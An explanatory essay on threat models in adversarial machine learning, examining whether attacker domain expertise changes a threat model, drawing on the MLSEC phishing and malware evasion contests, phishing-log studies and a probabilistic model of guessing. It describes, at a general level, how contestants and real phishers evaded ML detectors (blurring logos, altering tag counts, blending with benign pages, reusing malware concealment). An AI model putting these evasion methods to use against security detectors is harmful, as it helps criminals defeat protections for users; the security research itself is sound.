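# Does an attacker's domain expertise define a different threat model?

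## What does a threat model say about the attacker's knowledge?

Phishing is the use of a fake web page, often a copy of a bank's login page, to collect passwords from people who think it is real. Security companies run detectors that find and block such pages. Many of these detectors use machine learning (ML) to learn from examples how to tell phishing pages from genuine ones. A criminal who wants a page to stay up has to get it past the detector, which security researchers call evasion.

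Suppose two people each try to get a phishing page past a detector. Neither has seen the detector's code. Both know only that it takes in a page's HTML, the markup that a browser turns into a visible page, and decides whether to block the page. One has built websites for fifteen years. The other has never written HTML and uses a phishing kit, a tool that automatically breaks into vulnerable websites and hides phishing pages inside them. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a survey of attacks on machine learning, gives such kits as an example of how automation has opened attacks to people without skills. Does the detector face one threat or two?

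Testing the detector requires an attacker, so the tester has to decide what that attacker knows. Testers record this in a threat model, a description of the attacker's goal, knowledge, capabilities and strategy. They judge the system's security against this model.

### The ML model and the ML system

An ML model is a function, learned from training data, that turns an input into a prediction, such as a web page into a probability that the page is phishing. An ML system is the whole product around one or more models. It preprocesses the input, applies hand-written rules, runs the models, post-processes their output and sometimes sends doubtful cases to a human. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that researchers have studied the model and neglected the system. It reviews 88 papers on attacks against ML, or defences against such attacks,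 from the 2019 to 2021 editions of four leading security conferences. In nearly 80% of them, the experiments used a single model with nothing around it.

Real products, by contrast, have several components. The same paper describes a commercial phishing detector that combines several image classifiers (one attributes logos to companies, another compares pages visually, another finds input forms) and passes pages with uncertain scores to analysts. Facebook's spam defence has four layers, which check for automation, then for fake or stolen accounts, then for unusual behaviour, and only then classify the content of a post. A blocked spammer usually cannot tell which layer blocked them. In network intrusion detection, traffic that matches a known attack signature typically goes down a separate path with no ML on it, so an attacker could study the model at length and still send traffic that never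 reaches it.

How much an outsider can find out depends on the kind of system. An open system, such as the driving software OpenPilot, has public source code. A closed system, such as Google Translate, is proprietary. People can use it, sometimes for a fee or with a limit on queries (inputs whose outputs the sender can observe), but they cannot inspect its code or components. An invisible system gives the people it judges late, unclear or no feedback, so they may not know whether anything happened, when, or why. The commercial phishing detector is invisible to phishers. To see a verdict, a phisher would have to subscribe to the company's security product, fetch their own page and wait for it to appear on a blocklist. Some of the 88 papers include attacks on real products, but none of those products was invisible.

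### The four elements

The goal is what the attacker wants, which here is to get a phishing page past the detector. Other attackers want to make a system unusable for everyone, copy the model, or extract private training data. Knowledge is what the attacker knows about the target. Capabilities are what the attacker can do to the target, such as altering inputs, sending queries, or adding examples to the training data. Strategy is how the attacker uses this knowledge and these capabilities to reach the goal.

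*Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014) combines the four into an optimisation problem. The goal determines the quantity to minimise or maximise, the capabilities limit the changes the attacker can make, and the knowledge determines whether the attacker can compute the quantity exactly. In the paper's evasion case, the attacker looks for an input *x* that minimises *g*(*x*), the score the classifier uses to make its decision, where a low score means "legitimate". An attacker who does not know *g* trains a substitute classifier on their own data and minimises its score, *ĝ*(*x*), instead.

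The capabilities part of this scheme doesn't record the web developer's fifteen years of experience. Biggio and Roli use that part for the rules that a modified input must satisfy. For example, disguised malware must still do its damage. They write the set of permitted modifications to the starting samples *D*<sub>c</sub> as Φ(*D*<sub>c</sub>). For phishing, the set would contain the altered pages that still pass for the bank's. The application determines this set, so it is the same for both attackers, even though the developer can probably find many more of the pages in it.

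### Knowledge as a tuple

That leaves the knowledge element. Biggio and Roli describe it with four components:

θ = (*D*, *X*, *f*, *w*)

*D* is the training data. *X* is the feature set, the properties that the system extracts from each input and passes to the model, such as the number of links on a page. *f* is the learning algorithm and the objective it minimises in training, and *w* is the set of trained parameters. A hat over a letter means that the attacker has only limited knowledge of that component, typically in the form of a substitute they built.

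| Setting | Tuple | What the attacker has |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge | (*D*, *X*, *f*, *w*) | Everything |
| Limited knowledge, surrogate data | (*D̂*, *X*, *f*, *ŵ*) | The real feature set and the kind of algorithm; data from a similar source, and parameters estimated from those data |
| Limited knowledge, surrogate learner | (*D̂*, *X*, *f̂*, *ŵ*) | The real feature set, with substitutes for the rest |
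| Zero knowledge | (*D̂*, *X̂*, *f̂*, *ŵ*) | At best a rough idea of each component |

The perfect-knowledge setting gives the worst case. In the limited-knowledge settings, the attacker trains a surrogate classifier, crafts inputs that fool it, and tries those inputs on the real target.

Researchers differ on what belongs on this list. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, Šrndić and Laskov named the training data, feature set and algorithm. In 2014, Biggio and colleagues listed five components because they also counted the learned parameters and the feedback from the deployed classifier, such as the labels it gives test inputs. Others class access to that feedback as a capability. Biggio and colleagues also warned testers not to rely too heavily on an attacker's ignorance. A system that is safe only because outsiders do not know its features or algorithm depends on secrets its owner may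 fail to keep, so testers often assume that the attacker knows both.

None of these versions includes domain expertise, meaning skill in the field in which the system works. Every component is a fact about one particular detector. The ability to write HTML is not such a fact, so the kit's developer and its user are both described by (*D̂*, *X̂*, *f̂*, *ŵ*).

Expertise can still make some difference to the quantities marked with hats. The developer's estimate of the feature set is likely to be much closer to the truth than the kit user's, and the developer may also collect better practice data. But the notation marks good and bad estimates with the same hat.

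### What "white-box" and "black-box" leave open

Many papers use three labels instead of the tuple: white-box for an attacker who knows everything, black-box for one who knows nothing, and grey-box for anything in between. Apruzzese and colleagues found that papers on evasion define these labels in conflicting ways. Co and colleagues define a black-box attacker as one who knows nothing about the target model and has no surrogate dataset to practise on, while Suya and colleagues give the attacker ready-trained models for the same task. Tang and colleagues go further and let the attacker know the model's architecture, optimisation algorithm and hyper-parameters (the settings a developer chooses before training), but not its parameters.

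The other labels are also used inconsistently. Shan and colleagues use "white-box" for an attacker who knows the model's architecture and parameters but cannot access the training data, while Hui and colleagues call almost the same attacker "grey-box".

The knowledge a threat model gives the attacker can make a large difference to how strong an attack looks. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviews 25 studies of privacy attacks that exploit explanations, the extra outputs with which an ML system shows users why it made a prediction. Oksuz and colleagues point out that "black-box" may refer either to a service that returns only a label or to one that returns gradients, which tell the attacker how the model's output would shift with each small change to the input. In one of the reviewed studies, Milli and colleagues copied a model that recognises handwritten digits. The copy reached 95%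 accuracy after 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 queries that returned only labels. The model's parameters can stay secret in both cases, so a reader who sees only the word "black-box" could misjudge how many queries the attack needs by a factor of a hundred.

Papers also often leave unclear what the box contains. Most authors who say "white-box" mean the ML model, but attackers deal with the whole ML system. Apruzzese and colleagues note that an attacker who knows everything about the model and nothing about the preprocessing has only limited knowledge of the system. They cite an attack by Xiao and colleagues on object recognition that exploited a preprocessing step and left the model alone. Preprocessing turned the attacker's image into a picture of something else, which the model then labelled correctly. A full description of what the attacker knew about the model would have left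 out the preprocessing step that the attack relied on.

So they recommend replacing the box terms with "perfect", "limited" or "zero" knowledge of each named component. The two phishers might have zero knowledge of the models, any hand-written rules, and what happens to a page with an uncertain score, but limited knowledge of the input handling (they know it reads HTML). This is a much better description than "black-box", but it is still the same for both phishers.

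### System knowledge, domain expertise and ML expertise

The trouble is that "knowledge" in ordinary English covers several things that an attacker can have separately.

An attacker has system knowledge if they learn from a leaked document that a particular detector never uses a page's scripts. They have domain expertise if they know a dozen ways to write HTML that look identical in a browser but differ completely in the source. They have ML expertise, a general skill in machine learning and in attacks on it, if they know how to train a substitute model from a detector's outputs and craft inputs against the substitute.

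The three kinds of knowledge differ in how useful they remain when the company replaces its detector. The leaked document becomes useless. Skill in HTML works just as well against the next phishing detector, but not against a malware scanner. Skill in training substitute models helps against both.

Biggio and Roli argue that even a "zero knowledge" attacker must know something about the feature set, because an attacker with no idea of the features would not know what to change. Their example is a malware detector based on dynamic analysis, which runs a program and records what it does. Padding the malware with code that never executes would not affect this detector's verdict. The attacker therefore has to know, or find out, at least which kind of features the system uses.

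That knowledge could come from a leak, but an experienced malware author can often work it out from what a scanner of that type would have to look at. The web developer would likewise expect a phishing detector to examine login forms and links to other domains. It seems best to call the conclusion system knowledge, since it concerns this detector and may be false of it, and to call the means of reaching it domain expertise. This makes the distinction usable, but it has the awkward consequence that two attackers who start with the same system knowledge may soon differ in it.

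The difficulty largely disappears with images. The features are the pixels, as Biggio and Roli observe, so an expert has little to infer. This may partly explain why ML security research has been able to leave domain expertise out of its definitions. Of the 88 papers that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed, 63% evaluated on images and only 5% on malware, phishing or intrusion detection.

### Whether newer taxonomies make room for expertise

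Oksuz and colleagues replace the box labels with a six-part description of an attack:

𝒯 = ⟨*G*, *K*<sub>M</sub>, *O*, *A*<sub>E</sub>, *K*<sub>D</sub>, *Q*⟩

*G* is the goal, *K*<sub>M</sub> the attacker's knowledge of the model, *O* the form of the returned prediction, *A*<sub>E</sub> how the attacker obtains an explanation, and *Q* the number of queries and whether the attacker can adapt them during the attack. The remaining term, *K*<sub>D</sub>, stands for "auxiliary data and knowledge", wording that could include domain expertise.

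The authors use *K*<sub>D</sub> more narrowly, giving as examples practice datasets and facts about how the data are distributed. In a study by Aïvodji and colleagues, attackers who knew only how each feature was distributed on its own built a copy that agreed with the target model about 93% of the time after 1,000 queries. Luo and colleagues tested one attacker who had auxiliary data from the input distribution and a weaker one without it. In Oksuz and colleagues' list of what future papers should report, the corresponding entry covers assumptions about auxiliary data and how well those data match the real distribution. A domain expert may already know some of this (a loan officer has a fair idea of how incomes are distributed), and *K*<sub>D</sub> could reasonably include that knowledge. As the authors apply the term, it does not cover what the expert can do with a web page or a program.

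The 2025 taxonomy of adversarial machine learning from the US standards body NIST (AI 100-2) keeps the white-box, grey-box and black-box labels. For attacks on predictive AI, it classifies attackers by how much they know about the ML system. White-box means full knowledge, including the training data, architecture and hyper-parameters, and the definition also covers attackers who know which defences are in place. Black-box means minimal or no knowledge, possibly with query access. One of NIST's grey-box examples is an attacker who knows the model and its parameters but not the training data, the same knowledge that Shan and colleagues called white-box. NIST singles out knowledge of the feature representation as an important assumption in cybersecurity, finance and healthcare, where systems extract features before training. An expert has the most to infer in these fields, but the taxonomy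 does not grade attackers by how well they could infer it.

Apruzzese and colleagues came closest to the question when they coded the 88 papers. For each paper, they recorded whether the attacker knew the model's parameters, could observe its output, had any control over the training data, and knew what type of data the model takes in, such as images, malware or text. The attacker nearly always knew the data type, as would both the web developer and the user of the phishing kit.

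An anonymous reviewer of a paper by Apruzzese and colleagues read that the top three teams in a phishing-evasion contest all succeeded through domain knowledge, and asked whether attackers with different degrees of such knowledge represent different threat models. Apruzzese and colleagues called this a tough question and answered no, because security has to account for experts anyway. They said the threat model should state what the attacker knows about the ML system, then assume the attacker is an expert in every component the attacker is aware of.

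## What did expertise contribute when every contestant knew equally little about the system?

The contest behind the reviewer's question was the phishing track of the 2021 Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition (MLSEC), which the security company CUJO AI hosted with Microsoft and others. Earlier editions covered only malware. HTML is easier to modify than a compiled program, and the organisers added phishing to attract people without malware experience. Microsoft's *Attack AI systems in Machine Learning Evasion Competition* (2021) quotes Zoltan Balazs, a cofounder of the contest, as saying the new track would "lower barriers to entry".

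Each contestant received ten made-up phishing pages and had to change their source code so that seven detectors classified them as genuine, while the pages still looked exactly the same in a browser. Contestants couldn't see inside the detectors, but they could submit a page and get back a probability that it was phishing. A probability below 0.1 counted as an evasion and earned one point, so the maximum score was 70. Contestants had 42 days and unlimited queries, but ties went to the team that had used fewer.

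All the contestants started with the same knowledge of the system, which was almost none. Apruzzese and colleagues told the reviewer that the contestants knew only that the system analysed web pages as HTML. Differences in their results had to come from something else, such as skill, effort or luck.

CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track* (2021) lists nine entrants, four of whom scored 70. Apruzzese and colleagues obtained these four teams' submission dates from the organisers.

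| Rank | Queries | First submission | Last submission | What is known of the team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 320 | Day 31 | Day 42 | Two data scientists; published their method |
| 2 | 343 | Day 31 | Day 41 | Nothing |
| 3 | 608 | Day 5 | Day 12 | One person; published his method |
| 4 | 9,982 | Day 17 | Day 42 | Probably used automation |

Apruzzese and colleagues cite write-ups only from the first- and third-placed teams, so they have evidence of expertise for two teams, although the reviewer assumed that all of the top three had succeeded through domain knowledge. CUJO AI's *Announcing the Winners of the 2021 MLSEC* (2021) omits the second-placed team and gives second place to Ryan Reeves, who was third on the leaderboard.

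### How expertise saved queries

The winners, Vladislav Tushkanov and Dmitry Evdokimov, worked for the security company Kaspersky. They first considered copying the detectors by training substitute models on the detectors' outputs, which requires ML expertise and many queries but little knowledge of phishing. They dropped this plan when they saw that the leader had a perfect score with 343 queries. They wrote that they instead had to rely on "our domain expertise and pure chance".

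The expertise helped in several ways. Their work on phishing detection had taught them many of the disguises that real phishers use, so they had a stock of ideas to try. They sent in some ordinary pages, including one from Wikipedia, to see how the detectors scored harmless content. The answers came back so fast that they thought the detectors probably read the HTML as text, without rendering the page. They also noticed that the last three detectors often gave identical scores, and stopped testing every idea on all three. They used their own script to check whether a modified page still looked right, which required no queries.

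Several disguises failed. They guessed from the pattern of failures that the detectors were reacting to the number of HTML tags and the mix of characters on the page. A disguise designed around this guess got nine of the ten pages past all seven detectors, with about 50 queries left.

The winners began with practically no system knowledge and, without a leak or thousands of queries, ended with a fair idea of the feature set. In Biggio and Roli's notation, their *X̂* had become much more accurate. They learned more from each query than a beginner would have, because they had a better idea of what to ask and what the answer might mean.

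Reeves used his knowledge differently, combining the phishing page in small steps with a genuine page that all seven detectors accepted. He found the genuine page by going through a list of popular websites. Preserving the phishing page's appearance required a good understanding of how browsers build pages. He also relied more on the detectors' outputs than the winners did, which may be why he needed almost twice as many queries.

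CUJO AI's own testers had some knowledge of the detectors' internals and used basic ideas similar to the winners', yet they needed about 5,000 queries to reach the maximum score, more than 15 times the winners' total. This is weak evidence that a little extra system knowledge helps less than skill in using what one has.

 The testers were not competing and had no reason to save queries.

At the other extreme, the last-place entrant sent 110,222 queries and scored 3 points. The cause may have been a bad script, but either way, the volume of queries did not make up for a lack of good ideas about what to change.

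The low query totals are less remarkable than they look, for two reasons. First, the seven detectors were variants of the same approach, which CUJO AI made progressively harder to beat by limiting how far extreme values of certain features could sway the result. The company also expected that a trick would usually work on all ten pages or on none. Once a team found a trick that beat the hardest detector, it had most of the 70 points. Second, a complete submission took 70 queries, so the winners had at most 250 left, which is still few, for finding one good trick and correcting mistakes.

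It is also hard to say which kind of expertise helped the winners most. Apruzzese and colleagues state in their conference slides that the first and third teams relied only on domain expertise, but the winners were data scientists who worked on phishing detection. Knowing how phishers disguise a page is domain expertise, while inferring what a model is sensitive to from a handful of probabilities looks more like ML expertise. The contest did not measure either kind, and with four perfect scores, there would be little variation in the results to correlate with them.

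### Queries and time as measures of effort

Researchers often measure the effort an attack takes by its number of queries. On that measure, the winners did 47% better than Reeves and 97% better than the fourth team. But Reeves had finished by day 12, while the winners made their last submission on day 42, the final day of the contest.

Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that the winning attack took eight times as much time as Reeves's, because it took two people 42 days and Reeves, working alone, 12. But 84 person-days against 12 is a factor of seven. The larger problem is that these are calendar days, and nobody recorded how many of them the contestants spent working. The organisers logged submissions but not individual queries, so the data don't show what the winners did before day 31. Counting from each team's first submission to its last gives 7 days for Reeves and 22 person-days for the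 winners, a factor of about three, but that figure is no better because it leaves out all the work before the first submission.

Elapsed time can overstate the work a contestant did. In Embrace the Red's *Microsoft Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition*, an account from the previous year's malware contest, the contestant who eventually came second describes taking the lead, resting "for weeks", and returning to the task the night before the deadline. Apruzzese and colleagues' method would count those weeks as work.

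Contestants also had a good reason to finish late. The leaderboard was public, so from day 12 everyone could see from Reeves's result that a perfect score was possible and that they needed fewer than 608 queries to win. Apruzzese and colleagues think the two lower totals would probably not have happened without him. A criminal attacking an invisible system has no leaderboard and may not know whether the detector can be beaten.

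According to the leaderboard, the second team completed its 343-query solution on day 41, and the winners submitted nine pages that beat every detector only seven hours later. Apruzzese and colleagues find it hard to believe the winners' story that they started work only after seeing the 343, especially as the winners had already made a submission on day 31. This can't be settled without the missing query logs, but it makes little difference to the role of expertise. If the winners were instead trying to beat 608 queries, they would still have had far too few for the copying attack, judging by the thousands that the fourth team used.

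The fourth team's effort is even less certain. Apruzzese and colleagues infer from the team's query count that it automated the attack, and suggest that this took less human work. This is plausible because a script can run overnight, but writing one that succeeds may take longer than trying a few good ideas by hand, and this team made submissions over 25 days.

On their conference poster, Apruzzese and colleagues call an attacker's time "more relevant than queries". The contest does not establish this in general, because which matters more depends on the target. Facebook's first layer of defence blocks rapid automated queries, so an attacker there might be willing to spend a week to save a hundred of them. An attacker with a copy of a detector on their own computer can query it all night for almost nothing, so their own time matters more.

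The contest supports a more modest claim. Among attackers who start with the same system knowledge, expertise can replace queries, and a query count leaves out the effort of gaining that expertise. Apruzzese and colleagues suggest estimating human effort from the time needed to write the attack's code, for example by using the dated changes in a code repository, though they admit this is imperfect. This estimate would also leave out the years the Kaspersky team had already spent looking at phishing pages.

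### The malware contests

The 2020 malware contest had a phase for defenders and then one for attackers. Microsoft's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Invites Researchers to Defend and Attack* (2020) explains that attackers had worked against open models in 2019 but would face closed ones in 2020. To enter, a detector had to catch at least 90% of the malware in a hidden test set, raise false alarms on no more than 1% of harmless files, and answer within five seconds. The attackers then received 50 malware samples and had to disguise them without breaking them.

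*Against All Odds* (Quiring, Pirch and colleagues, 2020) describes the winning system, which combined several different classification models with a stateful defence that considers earlier queries when judging a new one. The designers had thus planned for attackers who would learn by trial and error. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, the system stopped 77% of the malware that attackers submitted.

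The detector stopped none of the winning attackers' 50 finished samples, which also evaded every other detector. This is compatible with the 77% figure, which covers submissions from all attackers, including failed attempts. The figure would have been lower if more attackers had been as good as the winners.

*No Need to Teach New Tricks to Old Malware* (Ceschin, Botacin and colleagues, 2020) describes a simple winning attack that used concealment techniques malware authors already knew. The paper also shows that different techniques exploit different types of detector, such as models that count features and models that read a file's raw bytes. Expertise here meant knowing which existing technique to use, so a beginner would not necessarily have found the attack, even though it was simple. Ceschin had done ML research since 2015 and Botacin had analysed malware since 2012, according to their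 2021 seminar slides.

But this contest is a poor test of what expertise contributes when contestants know equally little about the system. CUJO AI's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Results and Behind the Scenes* notes that the winning attackers had also come second in the defenders' phase, so one of the detectors they had to evade was their own, and they knew everything about it.

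According to a write-up from UFPR, the Brazilian university where they worked, they also prepared by adding the contest's models to their own sandbox, an isolated environment for running malware safely. They could test samples there as often as they liked and submit only those that passed. A count of queries to the contest's server would include neither these local tests nor the work of building the sandbox.

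Malware that no longer works is much easier to get past a detector than malware that does, but it is useless to a criminal. A mistake by the organisers of the 2020 contest showed how much of the difficulty lay in keeping the malware working. For the last five days, a bug made the checking system accept every sample, even those that crashed. When CUJO AI corrected the results, the apparent winner lost first place.

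Kaspersky's malware team had similar trouble in 2021. Two data scientists and a security expert trained their own neural network on a public dataset and used its gradients to choose changes that would make malware look harmless. The changes worked well against other models the team had trained on the same data, but five of the six contest detectors still caught the files. The team then studied which features the detectors seemed to depend on and used hand-designed rules to disguise the files. This would have earned about 180 points and second place if every file had still behaved as before in the contest's sandbox, but some did not, and the team came sixth. The team partly blamed technical faults in the contest system, which had forced it to test on a different set-up.

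Ceschin and Botacin won again that year, using 600 queries to achieve 196 of a possible 300 evasions. They also won the defenders' phase. CUJO AI said the double win was no coincidence, because contestants used their "intimate knowledge of their own defenses" when they attacked. Someone who saw only the scores could easily have mistaken this system knowledge for domain expertise.

The 2022 edition, reviewed in Adversa AI's *MLSec 2022* (2022), paired phishing with facial recognition. The phishing task again had ten pages, now with eight detectors and a maximum of 80 points, according to the second-placed contestant's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition*. *Evading Anti-Phishing Models*, by Gao, Ampel and Samtani, is another account by participants. Such accounts help show how people found their attacks, but because they come only from contestants who chose to write them, they cannot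 show how often equally skilled people failed.

CUJO AI asked contestants about their backgrounds after the 2021 contest. Half of the respondents came from information security, 38% from machine learning and 12% from general software engineering. CUJO AI published these figures for the contest as a whole, without linking them to scores. A breakdown by score, with the hours each contestant had worked, would have come much closer to showing how much expertise helped.

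## How much of a real attack is guessing?

The phishing contestants had a big advantage over criminals because they could see after every query whether a change had helped. An attacker without such feedback has to guess, that is, act on an unconfirmed hypothesis about how the system works. Apruzzese and colleagues told their reviewer that guessing is a crucial part of real attacks. They also point out that in the few recorded cases of real attackers beating ML systems, the attackers seem to have guessed, either at random or by a rule of thumb.

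If that is right, much of the value of domain expertise may come from better guesses. But novices sometimes guess correctly too, so we may learn little about an attacker from the outcome of an attack.

### Why blocked attackers have to guess

A spammer who wants to post a pornographic image on Facebook, with text that tempts people to click a link, has to get past four layers of defence, in the order Automation, Access, Activity and Application. Only Application examines the image, using the kind of deep-learning model that research papers usually attack. Access has to catch fake advertiser accounts and stolen access tokens as well as ordinary fake accounts. Activity checks whom the account interacts with, what mix of actions it takes and how fast it takes them.

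Suppose Facebook removes the post because the account looks fake. The spammer may think the image was too explicit and blur it. The blurred version will also fail, and the spammer may then wrongly conclude that blurring doesn't work.

The layers also influence one another. If the fake-account detector in the second layer flags an account as suspicious, but without enough confidence to block it, Facebook may lower the number of actions the account can take before the third layer, Activity, stops it. A separate response stage then determines whether to ban the user, remove the content, show a CAPTCHA (a test meant to tell people from bots) or take no action yet. The same post can get different responses at different times, for reasons outside the spammer's control, so even repeating an experiment may not give a clear answer.

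A patient spammer could post rarely, imitate an ordinary user and change one thing at a time. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that such spammers are harder to detect, but expect them to be rare, because each spam post earns so little that spammers need to send many. Their paper has a co-author at Meta, Facebook's parent company, and gives no figures for how many spammers each layer of the defence stops. Its description of the defence does explain why a spammer can run many experiments and learn little from them.

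Many other systems allow few experiments. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey, conducted between April and July 2023, of 271 people who worked with AI in industry. One question was how many queries an outsider could send to their system.

| Queries available to an outsider | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
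| None | 36.5% |
| Fewer than 100 | about 15.5% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% |
| Unlimited | about 15.5% |
| No answer | 19.1% |

The winners of the phishing contest used 320 queries and would therefore have been unable to attack at least 52% of the respondents' systems. Published attacks match these query limits poorly. Grosse and colleagues compared their results with evasion papers in which the attacker cannot see inside the model. Eight of those papers described attacks that needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, a range that hardly any respondent reported, and only two described attacks that needed fewer than 100.

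The survey covers AI systems in general, and only about one respondent in seven worked in cybersecurity. It also measures the access that companies intend to give. A phisher doesn't need a company's permission to put up a page that its detector will scan, but does need some way to see the verdict. In 7.4% of the replies, outsiders could send inputs to the system but not see its outputs, so an attacker could try any number of ideas without learning from the system which ones worked.

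Network intrusion detection is a similar case. elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, point out that outsiders cannot query these detectors because they are internal systems. Drawing on earlier papers, including one by Apruzzese and colleagues, they judge the most practical attack to be a blind change to the traffic, which requires no queries and no knowledge of the model. Their own experiments, on about 2,200 model configurations, used attackers with perfect knowledge of the model.

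### What phishers try

To find out what real attackers do, Apruzzese and colleagues first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. In August 2022 it held more than 1,600 reports. The search term "evasion" returned two reports, and "adversarial machine learning" returned six.

They then searched the logs of the commercial phishing detector that passes uncertain cases to analysts, looking only at pages that imitated the 40 websites phishers copied most in July 2022. The detector had analysed hundreds of thousands of inputs that month and marked 9,174 as uncertain. Two of the researchers looked through screenshots of these pages for possible adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered to make a model misclassify them. They stopped after finding 100 candidates in about 4,600 pages.

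Only about 2% of the inspected pages looked like possible attacks on the model. The rest confused the detector for ordinary reasons, such as a new logo missing from its training data.

The 100 candidate pages used simple tricks. The phisher altered the style of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23 and cropped images on 20. Sixteen pages left out the company name, 13 had no logo and 12 used a different one. Less common tricks included stretching the logo (11 pages), piling up or repeating forms and images (10), changing the background (8), disguising words related to logging in (6) and masking parts of the page (3). These counts add up to 147, so some pages used more than one trick.

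Blurring a logo makes sense as a disguise only if the phisher thinks some software reads logos. Phishers can't see the detector, so this is a guess, and a good one, because the detector does use image classifiers. But it may not be a guess about this detector. Phishers have used tricks against software that reads text in images for decades, and some of the phishers behind these pages may have copied those tricks, benefiting from others' expertise without having any themselves.

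The paper acknowledges that the attackers may have used a more sophisticated method than guessing. A page made with the help of a model's gradients can be very hard to tell from one made by educated guessing, and according to the paper, the only way to be certain would be to ask the attacker. The paper still considers guessing more likely, because the simple tricks take little effort and often work.

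The way the study chose its pages is another reason for caution. It examined only pages with uncertain verdicts, so it would have missed any page that fooled the detector into a confident "genuine" verdict. It also selected candidates by eye, and would have missed changes too small to see. Both choices make gradient-based attacks harder to find. The study is good evidence that phishers use simple tricks and that these tricks can confuse a commercial detector, but much weaker evidence that phishers use nothing else.

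The study also counts pages rather than attempts. Nobody knows how many versions each phisher had already tried, so we can't tell from the study how much of the work was guessing.

### A model of guessing

A small model helps to show what expertise might add. Suppose that a phishing detector has one weak point, and that the attacker can think of five candidates: the logo, the company name, the login form, the links and the amount of text. The attacker gives each candidate a probability, tries the most likely one first and works down the list. Write these probabilities in order as *p*<sub>1</sub>, *p*<sub>2</sub> and so on. The probability of success within *k* tries is the sum of the first *k*:

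*P*(success within *k* tries) = *p*<sub>1</sub> + *p*<sub>2</sub> + … + *p*<sub>k</sub>

The expected number of tries is each rank multiplied by its probability, added up:

*E*(tries) = 1·*p*<sub>1</sub> + 2·*p*<sub>2</sub> + … + *n*·*p*<sub>n</sub>

A novice has no idea which of the five candidates is right and gives each a probability of 0.2. An expert has seen many detectors and gives the candidates probabilities of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05. We assume for now that these beliefs are accurate, so the expert's first choice would be right for 60% of the detectors they meet.

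| | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Success on the first try | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Success within two tries | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Success within three tries | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Success within four tries | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Success within five tries | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Expected number of tries | 3 | 1.75 |

In this model, the expert is three times as likely to succeed on the first try but has no advantage by the fifth, so expertise matters most when the attacker has few tries. This fits the contest, where a good stock of ideas saved queries. It also suggests that expertise should matter more against the many systems in Grosse and colleagues' survey that allow few queries or none.

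This conclusion depends on the novice having the right answer on their list. If they had never thought of two of the five candidates, their chance of success would never exceed 0.6, however many queries they sent. The last-placed entrant in the phishing contest, who sent a huge number of queries and earned almost nothing, may have had the same problem. Expertise can therefore both improve the order of the list and add candidates to it, but unlimited queries make up only for a bad order.

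Expertise can also mislead an attacker. If the detector's designers had anticipated the usual tricks and protected the logo best, the expert might try the changes in exactly the wrong order. The expert would then need 4.25 tries on average, more than the novice's three. Kaspersky's malware team had a milder version of this problem when changes that worked well on its own models mostly failed against the contest's detectors.

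So far, each failed try has eliminated one candidate. At Facebook it wouldn't, because the spammer can't tell which layer blocked the post. Suppose there are four layers, each with one weak point among five candidates, and a post gets through only if it exploits all four weak points. If Facebook named the layer responsible for each block, the attacker could solve one layer at a time, and the novice would need 9 attempts on average and the expert 4.

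If the attacker learns only that the post failed, they have 5<sup>4</sup> = 625 combinations to search. The novice now needs 313 attempts on average, while the expert, who starts with the most likely combinations, needs about 52. Hiding which layer rejected the post makes the attack much harder for both of them, but increases the expert's advantage from roughly twofold to sixfold.

These figures aren't estimates for Facebook. Real layers may have several weak points or none that the attacker can reach, and an expert who is wrong about one layer may well be wrong about the next. Responses also vary, so an attacker might reject the correct combination because it happened to fail once. Still, it seems plausible that the less an attacker learns from failure, the more their initial beliefs matter.

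### Can anyone tell skill from luck?

Apruzzese and colleagues told the reviewer that domain knowledge is impossible to quantify. They said that perhaps all the contestants knew HTML perfectly and one started with a lucky guess.

The model shows how far this argument goes. Suppose a defender thinks that an attacker is equally likely to be the novice or the expert, and then sees them succeed on the first try. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the attacker is the expert is

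0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.75

That leaves a one-in-four chance that it was the novice. If experts are rare, the evidence is weaker still. Among 100 attackers of whom 10 are experts, about 6 experts and 18 novices would succeed on the first try, so three quarters of these successes would come from lucky novices. A single success is therefore weak evidence of skill, and so is a leaderboard that records each team's final result only once.

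But a longer record would help distinguish an expert from a novice. Starting from even odds, two first-try successes against unrelated systems would make it 90% likely that the attacker is an expert, and three would make it 96% likely. Beating the seven detectors in the phishing contest would not count as seven such successes, because the detectors were variants of one another. A success that is hard to achieve by luck is also stronger evidence of expertise. In the four-layer example, the expert gets through on the first attempt 13% of the time and the novice 0.16% of the time, so the expert is 81 times as likely to succeed.

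"Impossible to quantify" therefore seems too strong. Researchers could test people's knowledge of HTML before a contest, or follow the same people through many contests. But they cannot work out a contestant's expertise from one result, which is all Apruzzese and colleagues had.

Defenders usually have even less to go on, since they see the attack and not the attacker. In *SHERLOC*, Choi, Ma and Alfeld (2026) asked what a defender can infer in that position. They describe an attacker by three of the usual elements of a threat model: knowledge (here, the attacker's beliefs about the model), capabilities and goal. For linear models, which compute a weighted sum of their inputs, they prove that an observed attack does not determine these three elements. For any attack, if any two of the elements are fixed, some value of the third makes that attack the attacker's best choice.

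A defender can't tell from an unaltered logo on a phishing page whether the phisher knows that the detector checks logos. The phisher may not know, or may know and leave the logo alone because victims would notice a change.

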